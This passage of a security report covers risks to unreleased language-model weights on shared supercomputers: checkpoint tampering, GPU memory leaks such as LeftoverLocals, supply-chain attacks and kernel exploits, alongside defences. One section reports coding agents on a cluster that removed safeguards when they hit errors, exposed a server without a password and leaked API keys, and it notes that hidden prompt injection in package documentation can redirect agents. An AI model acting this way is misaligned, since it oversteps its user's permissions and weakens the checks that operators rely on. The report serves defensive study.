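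Kerberos, an older login system, checks users as well. A central server issues each user a temporary ticket, and Lustre checks it before accepting the user's identity. An intruder with root on a node should then be able to pose only as users whose tickets are on that node, although a login node could hold tickets for many people.

Degremont's team installed Kerberos on a large cluster and measured its effect on a single client. Large transfers did not slow down, but operations such as creating files slowed by about 5% on average, and looking up folders' details slowed by 23%. These figures are for authentication only. The team did not use the modes that also protect data on the network because they were too slow. Installing Kerberos took considerable work, and at one stage Kerberos tickets became so large that they crashed Lustre.

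### Encrypting checkpoints

Users can also encrypt their files so that Lustre's servers store only unreadable data, which Lustre 2.15 fully supports. Buisson (2023), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, reports that encryption slows large writes by 5% to 10% and reads by less than 10%. This slowdown is negligible for checkpoints. One well-tuned simulation reached roughly 60 GB per second on LUMI's disk storage, about a quarter of its nominal speed. At that rate, saving a 980 GB checkpoint takes about 16 seconds, and a 10% loss of speed would add about two seconds.

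Encryption cannot protect a checkpoint from an intruder with root on the node where a job is reading or writing it. According to *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, encrypted data stays protected if its key is absent throughout the attack. A team can therefore protect its older checkpoints by removing their key after saving them.

The University of Tübingen explains to users of its Lustre system how to encrypt, lock and unlock their own folders. Only an empty folder can be encrypted this way, so a team should set up encryption before training starts. On a machine without this feature, the team can encrypt each finished checkpoint with an ordinary encryption program before copying it to LUMI-O, and keep the key elsewhere.

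### Tampering with a checkpoint

Copying a checkpoint requires only permission to read it. Changing it requires permission to write, which every project member probably has by default.

The team might not notice the change. The file keeps its name, its size stays the same because it contains the same number of weights, and its owner can reset the modification time. If someone damages the weights crudely, the training error jumps when the job resumes. If they only alter how the model answers questions about one politician or one border dispute, the average error over millions of tokens of mixed text may hardly change. Further training might weaken the alteration, so the best time for an attacker is after training ends and before the upload.

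Checkpoints saved in Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used, can contain instructions that run when a program loads them, so someone who altered a checkpoint could take over the account of whoever opens it. The newer safetensors format stores only numerical data and a description of it.

Encryption does not reliably reveal tampering either. Buisson notes that if someone overwrites one byte of an encrypted file, decrypting it yields garbage. With the cipher in Buisson's tests, the garbage is limited to one 16-byte block, which holds eight 16-bit weights. Someone without the key can damage the model this way but cannot choose how its answers change.

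A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, reveals a change because even one altered bit produces a different result. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 980 GB checkpoint takes about 16 minutes, or less if several processors work on separate files. The team has to store the hash away from LUMI, since an intruder who can replace the checkpoint can also replace a hash stored beside it. The team also has to calculate the hash as soon as the job has written the file, because a later hash would include any change made in between.

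A hash can show that a file has changed but cannot restore it, so the team also needs a copy that an intruder on LUMI cannot change. LUMI suggests LUMI-O for backups, but the project's members can edit files there by default. Many storage services offer object locks, which prevent anyone from overwriting a file for a set period. On LUMI-O, the command to set a lock appears to succeed but has no effect. A copy at another institution, under a different account, is safer than one on LUMI-O.

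For a published model, a digital signature is more useful than a hash alone. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. If Tilde signed its models, a government using TildeOpen could detect a replaced file even if someone had taken over Tilde's Hugging Face account. This protection depends on never putting the private key on the supercomputer and on users getting the public key from somewhere other than the model's download page.

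Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the model was sound to begin with. If someone changed the training data, or altered the weights in memory before the job saved them, the developer would hash and sign the altered model. To investigate, the developer could repeat part of the training from an earlier checkpoint it trusts. Repeating one day of training on TildeOpen's 768 modules takes about 18,400 GPU-hours. The result may still be inconclusive, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, so two runs without tampering can end with slightly different weights.

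## LeftoverLocals and data left on accelerators between jobs

File permissions protect a checkpoint on disk, but during training the same weights are also in the memory of hundreds of GPUs, where those permissions do not apply. When the job ends, the scheduler gives the GPUs to another user. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs, including some made by AMD, did not clear all their memory between users. After a large training job, the next user of its nodes would probably recover very little of the model this way. A small test job on a shared GPU is more exposed, because a single GPU may hold the whole model.

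### What can remain on a node

A GPU's main memory, also called global memory, holds the weights and the optimizer's state. The GPU also contains dozens of compute units, which do the arithmetic. Each has its own local memory, usually 16 to 64 kilobytes. Programs copy small blocks of a matrix there before multiplying them, because local memory is much faster to read than main memory. Registers hold the numbers currently in use.

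| Memory | What a training job keeps there | What normally removes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | Weights, optimizer's state, intermediate results | The GPU's driver or other system software |
| GPU local memory and registers | Small blocks of weights and inputs | The GPU's driver, but on some chips only if an administrator turns this on |
| Node memory | Training text, checkpoints on their way to disk | The Linux kernel, before another program gets the memory |
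| Shared-memory files | Data that the job's programs pass to each other | Someone deleting the file, or a restart |
| Local disk, where the node has one | Temporary files, copies of models | Someone deleting the file |

Shared-memory files look like ordinary files but exist only in the node's memory. They outlast the program that created them, and jobs that crash often leave some behind. On a node without a disk, the folder for temporary files is usually in memory too. If a developer copies a model there so that it loads faster, makes it readable by everyone and forgets to delete it, the next user can open it without exploiting any flaw in the GPU.

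### The LeftoverLocals experiment

Tyler Sorensen of Trail of Bits discovered LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), and the company published it on 16 January 2024. In the test, a "writer" program filled the GPU's local memory with a known value. A "listener" program, which could belong to another user, then read its own local memory before storing anything there. If it found the writer's value, the GPU had not cleared the memory in between. The listener needed no special privileges and could be less than ten lines long.

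Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google also found it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their devices did not have the flaw, and Trail of Bits saw no leak on Intel hardware.

The company then used a listener to spy on another user's conversation with a 7-billion-parameter language model running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. The listener recovered about 5.5 MB per GPU call, or about 181 MB per query. Only about 80 MB of this was weights. A model of this size takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the listener recovered roughly 0.6% of it.

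The leaked data was enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker could then download the complete weights and needed only the input to the model's last layer, which is about 4 KB and fits into local memory. By repeating the last layer's calculation, the attacker obtained the model's answer, with an occasional missing, repeated or wrong word. For the demonstration, the researchers had modified the victim's program by replacing one of its calculation routines with a version more typical of optimised software.

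Trail of Bits reconstructed the model's output. The same method would not work on an unreleased national model, because the attacker would have no public copy to finish the calculation with. Trail of Bits considered even the last layer's weights, about 128 MB, too large to steal in full. A listener that ran beside the same model for days might collect more fragments, but someone would still have to work out where each one belonged. The listener also has to run at the same time as the victim, because a program that starts after the victim has finished can read only what the last calculation left behind.

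### AMD's data-centre chips

AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* lists the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X data-centre chips among the products that need a fix. It does not list LUMI's MI250X separately, but that chip is a slightly larger version of the MI250 with the same design, so it very probably had the flaw too.

AMD fixed the flaw on the MI250 in version 6.3.1 of ROCm, its software for computing on GPUs. The supercomputer maker Eviden added this version to its bulletin, *Vulnerability in AMD (GPU Kernel)* (2024), in January 2025, a year after Trail of Bits published the flaw. Eviden had no firmware fix. It marked two of its server models "Unpatched" and advised customers to install AMD's driver. Eviden's bulletin does not cover LUMI, which HPE built, but LUMI's fix also has to come from AMD's software.

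After installing the new version, an administrator also has to turn on its protective mode. AMD leaves this mode off by default because it stops several programs from running on a GPU at once, which slows down centres that rely on this. When the mode is on, the driver runs a small program between jobs to clear the local memory and registers, according to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation. Administrators can also start this program by hand, so a centre could leave the mode off and have its scheduler run the program after every job.

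The cleaning program finishes before the GPU starts any new task. This order matters because a listener waiting in the queue could otherwise run before the memory is cleared. Trail of Bits found this problem in Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, which already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs but did so as a separate task.

Data left in a GPU's main memory would be far more serious, because it holds the complete weights. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, describes such a flaw in its Linux drivers, which AMD fixed in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD does not believe that products using ROCm had the flaw, and it appears to list all its Instinct data-centre chips, including the MI250, as unaffected. LUMI's users program its GPUs through ROCm, so their main memory should be safe from this flaw. AMD's belief is weaker evidence than a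 test result, however, and a centre can easily test its own nodes. Staff can fill a GPU's memory with a known pattern, end the job and look for the pattern from a second account.

### Attacks by another user of the same GPU

LeftoverLocals exploits uncleared memory. A group at the University of Toronto has since used a method called Rowhammer to attack data still in use. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program activates the same rows very rapidly, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip, even though the program is not allowed to change them.

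In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped only eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction turned off. A single flip reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to below 0.5%, a drop that is easy to notice. It changed the part of a 16-bit weight that sets its order of magnitude, so the weight became enormous.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more precise attack on the same type of card, again without error correction. The attack flipped bits in the page tables, which control what GPU memory each program may use. The attacking program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. It copied the weights of 7-billion-parameter models, about 16 GB, in roughly a minute and a half while another user's program was running them. The researchers also used the GPU to attack its driver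 and gained root access to the whole node. This last step works even if the attacker has the GPU to themselves. On a supercomputer, root access to one node could expose other projects' checkpoints on Lustre.

Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence against bit flips. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory, but can only detect two and may miss three. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a faster way to disturb memory rows, which produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with error correction off. With it on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the researchers showed that an attacker could still gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

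All these cards use GDDR6 memory. The main GPUs in LUMI, Alps and MareNostrum 5 use HBM, which has a different structure. The Toronto group tried its 2025 attack on an Nvidia A100, which also has HBM, and saw no bit flips. This is only moderately reassuring, because HBM's built-in error correction can hide single flips and the group has since made its attack far stronger. Nobody in these experiments has stolen a model from the kind of GPU used to train national models, but universities with A6000 cards in their clusters should treat the danger as real.

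Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested Nvidia's GH200, the chip in the supercomputers Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER. They divided it with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an Nvidia feature that splits one GPU into partitions for different users. The partitions shared counters that record which data the GPU uses most often. Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could send each other about 8,500 bits per second by influencing these counters. At that rate, TildeOpen's 60 GB of weights would take about 21 months to transfer. The thief would also need a program inside the victim's partition, which could probably send the weights over the network instead.

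A spy without an accomplice learned less. It could measure small delays in the shared driver to tell which language model the other user was running, with around 90% accuracy, and to estimate how many tokens the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6, but it could not read the weights. Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was too coarse. The researchers disagree with part of that reasoning, but Nvidia's assessment seems fair for a team that only wants to keep its weights secret.

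### Which jobs have neighbours

A training run the size of TildeOpen's uses whole nodes, so no other user's program runs on its GPUs at the same time. During training, this rules out a LeftoverLocals listener, a PAGE404 spy, and a Rowhammer attacker who needs to share the victim's GPU.

Most jobs on a research machine are small. On Polaris, an American supercomputer with four A100s per node, about 70% of jobs used no more GPU memory than one A100 has, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025). *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of the single-GPU jobs on another cluster kept less than 5% of the GPU's compute units busy on average, and recommends that such jobs share GPUs. Centres therefore have good reason to put several users on one GPU, since they can serve more people without buying hardware.

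Model developers also run small jobs to test checkpoints, compare versions and let colleagues try the model. During training, each of LUMI's processors has only an eighth of TildeOpen's weights, but a small job could load all of them onto one. Rounded to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 15 GB and fits easily on one GPU. At 16 bits it takes up 60 GB, which would just fit into the processor's 64 GB of memory. Copying all 60 GB at the speed of the GPUBreach attack would take less than six minutes.

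A team with an unreleased model should therefore request whole nodes for its tests as well, at least on machines that would otherwise place other users on the same GPU. On LUMI, a test that needs one processor then uses eight times as many GPU-hours. That is manageable for a few hours of testing, but less so for a service that colleagues use every day.

### Cleaning up between jobs

Giving a team whole nodes does not protect the data it leaves behind from the next user. Slurm can run a script on each node when a job ends, and centres commonly use it to stop leftover programs and delete temporary files. The same script can reset the GPUs or start AMD's cleaning program. Besides resets and reboots, Guo and colleagues suggest checking each node's health after a job, taking unhealthy nodes out of service, and checking that nobody has changed the firmware or critical files. They also advise centres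 to work with vendors on ways to clean GPUs, which is sensible because a centre can clear only the memory that the vendor's software lets it reach.

Rebooting is the most thorough of the common methods, but it adds proportionally more time to short jobs. A ten-minute reboot adds 0.7% to the time taken by a day-long job and doubles the time taken by a ten-minute one. A centre could reasonably reboot nodes only after long jobs or when a project asks for it, and use a quicker script after other jobs. With confidential computing, Nvidia's GPUs erase their memory before reuse, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

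Teams can do some of the cleanup themselves by deleting their shared-memory and temporary files at the end of each job. But commands at the end of a job script do not run if the node crashes, and often do not run if the job reaches its time limit. A team should therefore ask whether the centre's own cleanup script still runs in those cases, and whether a node stays out of service if that script fails. Clearing local memory from inside the job is harder because, according to Trail of Bits, users would have to change every GPU program that uses it, including routines deep inside software libraries.

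### How much of a large model the next user could recover

How much of a model the next user could recover depends almost entirely on whether the driver clears the accelerators' main memory between jobs. If it does, as AMD's bulletin implies for LUMI, the next user gets nothing from that memory. If clearing failed on one of TildeOpen's 192 nodes, the next user of that node might recover all the weights, because each node probably held a complete copy. If each copy were instead split across 16 nodes, one uncleared node would reveal only about a sixteenth of the weights.

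Local memory could reveal far less. Each MI250X processor has 110 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 7 MB. A node's eight processors have 58 MB, about 0.1% of the size of TildeOpen's weights. All 1,536 processors have 11 GB, less than a fifth of the weights' size, and much of it would hold duplicate data because the run trained 192 copies of the same model. In Trail of Bits' experiment, about half of the recovered data was the model's input rather than its weights. Registers might add some more, though they mostly hold intermediate results.

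To collect even this much, the next user would have to get all 192 nodes before another job overwrote the leftover data. Training jobs often end by saving a checkpoint, so the weights may no longer be in local memory when the next job starts. A later job on a few of the nodes would realistically recover well under 1% of the model, in unlabelled fragments that nobody could run. However, a forgotten copy of the weights in a shared-memory file would give the next user the whole model.

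## The torchtriton attack and software that users install themselves

A package that a user installs on a supercomputer runs with all of that user's permissions. It can read the project's checkpoints, copy SSH keys from the home directory and submit jobs. Login checks and file permissions do not stop it, because it acts as an authorised user. In December 2022 someone exploited this through PyTorch, the library most developers use to train language models.

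### Who checks the software

| Route | What it supplies | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Compilers, libraries and often a ready-made PyTorch, which users turn on with a command | The centre's staff build and test them |
| Spack and EasyBuild | Programs compiled on the machine from shared recipes | Volunteers review the recipes, and the tool normally compares each download with a recorded hash |
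| Python and conda packages | Ready-to-run libraries, often dozens at once | Hardly anyone beforehand on PyPI, the main Python index, where anybody can publish; volunteers review new recipes on conda-forge, a large conda collection |
| Containers | A complete software environment in one file | Whoever built it, which may be the centre, a manufacturer or a stranger |
| Downloaded models | Weights, sometimes with program code | Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware; the rest is up to the user |

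Even for modules, the staff mainly test whether the software works and runs fast. They can't read the source code of everything PyTorch depends on.

Centres also build containers for their users. LUMI (2026) announced in May that it would add its own AI container to its web interface. Containers are a convenient way to package software, but on a supercomputer they usually provide little isolation, because they run under the user's account and can normally access the home directory. Malicious code inside a container can therefore reach the same keys as code outside it.

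### torchtriton

PyTorch publishes a test version every night. In 2022 these nightly versions needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. The name was still free on PyPI, so an attacker could upload a different package under it without breaking into anything. As PyTorch (2022) explains, the installation program pip gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the fake package.

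The false package reached people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was safe, and the malicious program ran only if the user's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch found out on the afternoon of Friday the 30th. Nagoya University's *Security information about PyTorch* (2023) warned the university's users on 4 January. PyTorch's account does not include the number of downloads.

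The program collected the computer's name, the username, the list of local accounts and the environment variables (settings that programs pass to each other). It also took up to 1,000 files from the home directory and everything in the folder for SSH keys, but skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. The package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data, according to the cloud security company Wiz (2022), but the victims had no way to check.

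The size limit would have protected TildeOpen's 60 gigabytes of weights, but an SSH key is only a few kilobytes. If a member of a training team had installed the package on a shared cluster and kept a LUMI key with no passphrase there, the attacker could have logged in to LUMI as that member and copied the checkpoints. The environment variables might have included a token for uploading models to Hugging Face. The intruders at Fugaku had to take over servers before they could collect keys from home directories, but the torchtriton attacker did not, because users installed the malicious package themselves.

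The program sent the data out in DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. A firewall that blocks only web traffic lets these through, so a centre also has to watch for unusual queries and control which DNS servers its nodes can contact.

PyTorch renamed its package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI under the new name, so that nobody could repeat the trick with it.

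### LiteLLM and other packages in 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. A training team might use it to generate synthetic text or compare its model with others. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month when attackers compromised it on 24 March 2026, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had used to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM.

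The attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. The first ran only when a program imported the infected part of LiteLLM. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the second ran without any import. Python reads certain configuration files whenever it starts, and the attackers had put their code in one. PyPI blocked the package within a few hours.

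LiteLLM was compromised again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company accidentally published a master key in May, then removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. An attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release another malicious version. This version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

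Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), reports that the October version also ran whenever Python started. This is especially dangerous on a supercomputer, where a team often shares one Python installation in its project folder. If one member's update installs the malware, it runs under the account of every colleague who starts Python from that folder, including on all the nodes of the next training job.

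Attackers compromised other AI packages in the same year. Malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs, collected credentials, according to OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026). In May, a campaign against more than 170 JavaScript packages also hit the Python package of the French company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

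### Model files that run code

A downloaded model in the pickle format can be as dangerous as a package. The file can name any Python function and the values to give it, and the program that loads the file will call that function whether it rebuilds a matrix or runs a command on the computer.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default accepted only a short list of functions when it loads a file. Users of older versions could already turn this restriction on, but in April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw in those versions that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. Users can still turn the restriction off, and may be tempted to when an old checkpoint fails to load.

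Safetensors files avoid the danger because they contain no executable code. They offer no protection if someone has changed the model's weights, or if the model comes with separate Python files that the user agrees to run.

Safetensors is better suited to finished weights than to full checkpoints, which also contain settings and the state of random-number generators. Many training programs still save full checkpoints with pickle. Anyone who can write to a run's checkpoint folder may therefore be able to plant code that runs on all its nodes when the job resumes.

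### Copy Fail and the other kernel flaws of 2026

A malicious package or model gives an attacker access to one user's account. From there, the attacker can exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to gain root access, which exposes other projects' checkpoints. Nobody has publicly identified the exploit that the intruders used to do this in 2020, but in 2026 anyone could download an exploit of this kind.

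The best known of these flaws is CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw let an ordinary user change four bytes in the copy of any file they could read. That was enough to become root. SUSE, which makes the operating system on LUMI's login nodes, wrote that the exploit works every time and listed all its version 15 releases as affected.

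According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the kernel's security team received a report of the flaw on 23 March, and developers added the fix to the public source code on 1 April. The finders disclosed the flaw on 29 April, and a working exploit was online within a day. An attacker who studied the fix could have had a four-week head start. EGI's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) told the federation's sites to patch, protect or switch off affected systems by 13 May or risk suspension.

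A new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which ends any job running on that node. The centre can restart the node at once or wait for its jobs to finish. Sometimes it can disable the faulty part of the kernel in the meantime, but a flaw in the XFS file system in July had no such workaround, according to the University of Toronto's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation in XFS (“RefluXFS”)* (2026).

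Centres responded differently to Copy Fail. On 30 April, LUMI closed its login nodes for about three and a half hours but let jobs continue (LUMI, *login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode*). LRZ closed its AI systems for eight hours that day and ended all running jobs (LRZ, *Unscheduled Maintenance, 30 Apr 2026*). EPFL also kept jobs running, but checked all its installed programs for tampering and changed its passwords (SCITAS, *Security Update*, 2026).

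Letting jobs run is risky because an attacker may have submitted one before the login nodes closed, and it can still use the flaw on a compute node with the old kernel. When LUMI closed again from 6 to 9 July, it told users that queued jobs would also run as normal. CSC may have protected the compute nodes in some other way, but the notice does not mention it. For the next flaw, a day later, LUMI let running jobs finish but allowed no new ones to start (LUMI's *Security maintenance on compute nodes*). This is safer than letting queued jobs start, but less safe than ending all jobs.

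A language model team should prefer the strict option. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, a run the size of TildeOpen's loses at most 768 GPU-hours when a job ends early, about 0.05% of the total. Centres have a fair reason to wait for jobs to finish, since a chemist whose simulation cannot resume may lose days of work. But waiting can leave nodes without a fix for days. The Ohio Supercomputer Center began restarting nodes on 11 June as their jobs finished, and 29 nodes were still waiting six days later (*Rolling Reboot for Security Fix*, 2026).

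Special hardware and software add to the delay. Hamburg University of Technology shut down all its GPU nodes in mid-May and did not have them all back until 20 July, according to TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026). The new kernel also required an overdue Lustre update. In October, Aachen closed its cluster for two days while staff built a patched kernel themselves, and the first build was broken, according to RWTH Aachen's *RWTH High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2026). The centre in Erlangen, NHR@FAU, had done the same in July (NHR@FAU, 2026).

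By early July, UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) listed nine vulnerabilities, all with public exploit code, and attackers were already exploiting two of them. Dirty Frag, one of the nine, became public on 7 May, before a patch existed, according to OSG's *ZERODAY Important Linux Dirty Frag, CopyFail2 Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerabilities* (2026).

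AI is one reason for the pace of these discoveries. Researchers found Copy Fail with the help of AI analysis. Linux Pro Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* reports that the security company Qualys had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview search the kernel, and that the model found the XFS flaw and wrote a working exploit. Both flaws dated from 2017. There are probably more like them, so centres should plan for frequent emergency restarts.

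### Coding agents with a user's permissions

Researchers increasingly leave installation and debugging to coding agents, AI programs that edit files and run commands by themselves. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, measured agent use on Harvard's cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Users with agents made up 19.5% of those observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. The agents worked under their users' accounts, so the team had to infer from process records which commands came from a person.

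Some agents responded to an error by removing the safeguard that caused it. They opened files to every user on the machine, turned off the check that a download came from the right server, or ran scripts straight from the internet. One started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. The study gives no counts for most of these actions, and people do them too. But the agents issued commands about 20 times as fast as people and worked through nights and weekends, when nobody may be watching.

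Agents also read what they download, so an attacker can hide instructions in a package's documentation that an agent may follow as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. Among users with agents, 58.1% had them fetch code or packages from outside. The study reports no successful attack of this kind, but in three weeks it found 127 exposed API keys, which are passwords for online services. Agents had put such secrets in commands and logs that other users could read.

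Zheng and colleagues argue that a ban would be hard to enforce, since agents use the same commands as people. They propose that the system itself block dangerous actions, because an agent can get around a command filter by putting the command in a script. They also want actions such as changing permissions to require approval from a source other than downloaded text. A simpler precaution is to run the agent under an account without access to the unreleased weights.

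### Defences and the freedom researchers need

A centre can run a package mirror, its own copy of PyPI, and hold back new releases for a week. This delay would have kept out the fake torchtriton package and all three malicious LiteLLM versions, none of which stayed on PyPI for more than about five days. It would also hold back urgent security fixes unless staff let them through. Researchers who need last night's PyTorch build to fix a fault on their GPUs would have to ask for an exception, and a centre with thousands of users would get many such requests.

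Pinning takes less work. The team lists the exact version and hash of every package it uses, and pip rejects anything else. In March, LiteLLM's official container was not affected by the compromise because it used pinned packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. Pinning does not help if the team chooses a malicious version when it updates the list, so it works best if the team also waits before adopting new releases. For a run that lasts months, a team has good reason to keep its software unchanged anyway.

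Signing a container, like signing a model, does not prove that its contents were harmless to begin with. In October, LiteLLM's own release system published the attacker's version to the project's container registries as well as PyPI, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. If that system had signed its containers automatically, the malicious one would have had a valid signature.

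Blocking outgoing traffic limits the damage after all other defences have failed, because an attacker still has to send stolen keys and weights out of the machine. It is also the most disruptive defence, because users download data, send results to colleagues and follow their jobs on outside websites. LUMI's compute nodes have outgoing internet access, according to LUMI's *Changes after the update of January 2026*. A centre could block outgoing traffic only for jobs that handle unreleased weights, and let those teams download what they need beforehand. Attackers could still send data out through the login nodes, which every user needs for moving files.

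Teams can also separate risky software from valuable files. On LUMI, a package that someone installs for a training course can read the files of every project that person belongs to. Isambard-AI gives users a separate account for each project, so the package can reach only the project in which it runs, though separate accounts help little against a stolen laptop.

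## ABCI and the screening of foreign users

Computing centres can also protect a machine by choosing who gets an account. Japanese centres screen users for ties to foreign governments, employers and armed forces, because export-control law can treat access to a supercomputer as a transfer of technology abroad, even when the user is in Japan. EuroHPC mainly considers where a user works. ABCI (AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure) is the Japanese machine most closely tied to national language models. AIST, a national research institute, owns ABCI, and the institute's company, AIST Solutions, runs the service.

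### The machine and its models

*ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of ABCI, which AIST began bringing into service in November 2024. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, eight in each of its 766 compute nodes. Takano and colleagues want the machine to serve national needs such as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and run without relying on foreign companies.

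A job can take a whole node or a single GPU, so up to eight GPU jobs from different users may run on one node. Compute nodes reach the internet through gateway servers, not directly. Users can apply for permission to connect from compute nodes to outside networks, and since 2026 this permission has expired at the end of each financial year, according to ABCI's *Regarding the Validity Period Setting for External Network Communication Permissions* (2026). The expiry date is a simple safeguard that closes connections a team opened for one experiment and forgot.

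The first Swallow models were made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Japanese text, with support from an ABCI programme for language models, according to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024). Later versions build on newer foreign models and have up to 120 billion parameters. The Institute of Science Tokyo released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to ABCI's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発*.

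Other teams train models from scratch. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) trained its LLM-jp-4 models on about 11.7 trillion tokens, according to its project summary for ABCI. NII plans to release larger models by the end of March 2027. If it is training them on ABCI too, the system now holds unreleased checkpoints. NICT, the national communications research institute, built a model with 208 billion parameters, according to ABCI's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. At 16 bits each, the model's weights would take up 416 GB, about seven times as much as TildeOpen's.

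In ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026), AIST and its company announced a programme of large reservations for long runs. Reserving nodes also keeps other users' jobs away from unreleased weights.

### Getting an account and logging in

Individuals cannot apply to ABCI on their own. Under ABCI's (2024) terms of use, the applicant must be a company registered in Japan, or a university, public body or non-profit organisation located there. AIST can approve similar bodies that have their main office in Japan. The terms do not restrict who can own a company, so a foreign company's Japanese subsidiary could qualify. AIST Solutions revised the terms in March 2026, so details may have changed.

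The organisation names a responsible person, who lists the users and checks their identity. A staff card with a photograph is enough if it names the employer and confirms that the holder works there. Otherwise the user needs a card without a photograph and a copy of a document such as a passport or driving licence. The responsible person then ticks a box to confirm that the checks were done. AIST Solutions therefore relies on the employer to check identities, much as LUMI relies on a user's university, and normally doesn't see the documents. Users who apply directly have to attach copies. Everyone needs an e-mail address from their organisation, not a free webmail account.

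New users confirm their e-mail address with a code, choose a password for ABCI's web portal and register an SSH public key there, according to the ABCI application guide. They reach the machine by logging in to an access server and then a login node. The ABCI user guide calls this "two-step" authentication, but it is not the same as multi-factor login because both steps use an SSH key. The guide's sample settings use the same key file for both, and it mentions no one-time code and no expiry date. Someone who steals an unprotected key could probably pass both steps.

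A person who works on several projects for one employer has a single ABCI account for all of them, so malicious packages pose the same risk as on LUMI.

The 2024 terms promise "reasonable and appropriate" protection of users' data. Staff may not open the data without consent unless operations require it or a court or government body orders disclosure. Users must make their own backups. AIST Solutions accepts no liability for damage from incidents unless it caused them intentionally, so a team whose weights were stolen could expect no compensation.

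### How export law applies to remote computing

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires government permission to provide certain listed technologies to a foreign country. The Act also requires permission to provide them to a non-resident inside Japan, which officials call a "deemed export".

Universities apply export controls to supercomputers because users learn how to operate a controlled machine. Kyoto University's *Rules for Use of Supercomputers for Foreign Nationals* treats even giving someone access to user-only manuals as providing regulated technology, and warns of penalties for negligence. ABCI's terms accept non-residents only as an exception, and make users responsible for complying with the law when they send their own results abroad.

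Residence in this sense depends on nationality and circumstances. ABCI's *For Non-Residents* counts foreigners as residents once they work at an office in Japan or have spent six months in the country. Japanese citizens become non-residents if they work in an overseas office or live abroad for two years. A European using a Japanese machine from home, as HANAMI researchers might use Fugaku, would be a non-resident.

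Until 2022 a foreign government could get around this test by recruiting someone who already lived in Japan. Since 1 May of that year, the rules have also covered residents in three "specified categories":

- people with an employment or similar contract with a foreign company or government;
- people who receive a large financial benefit from a foreign government, which the economy ministry's guidance sets at a quarter or more of their annual income;
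- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The first category excludes people who have agreed that their Japanese employer's instructions take priority. The second can include students on foreign government scholarships.

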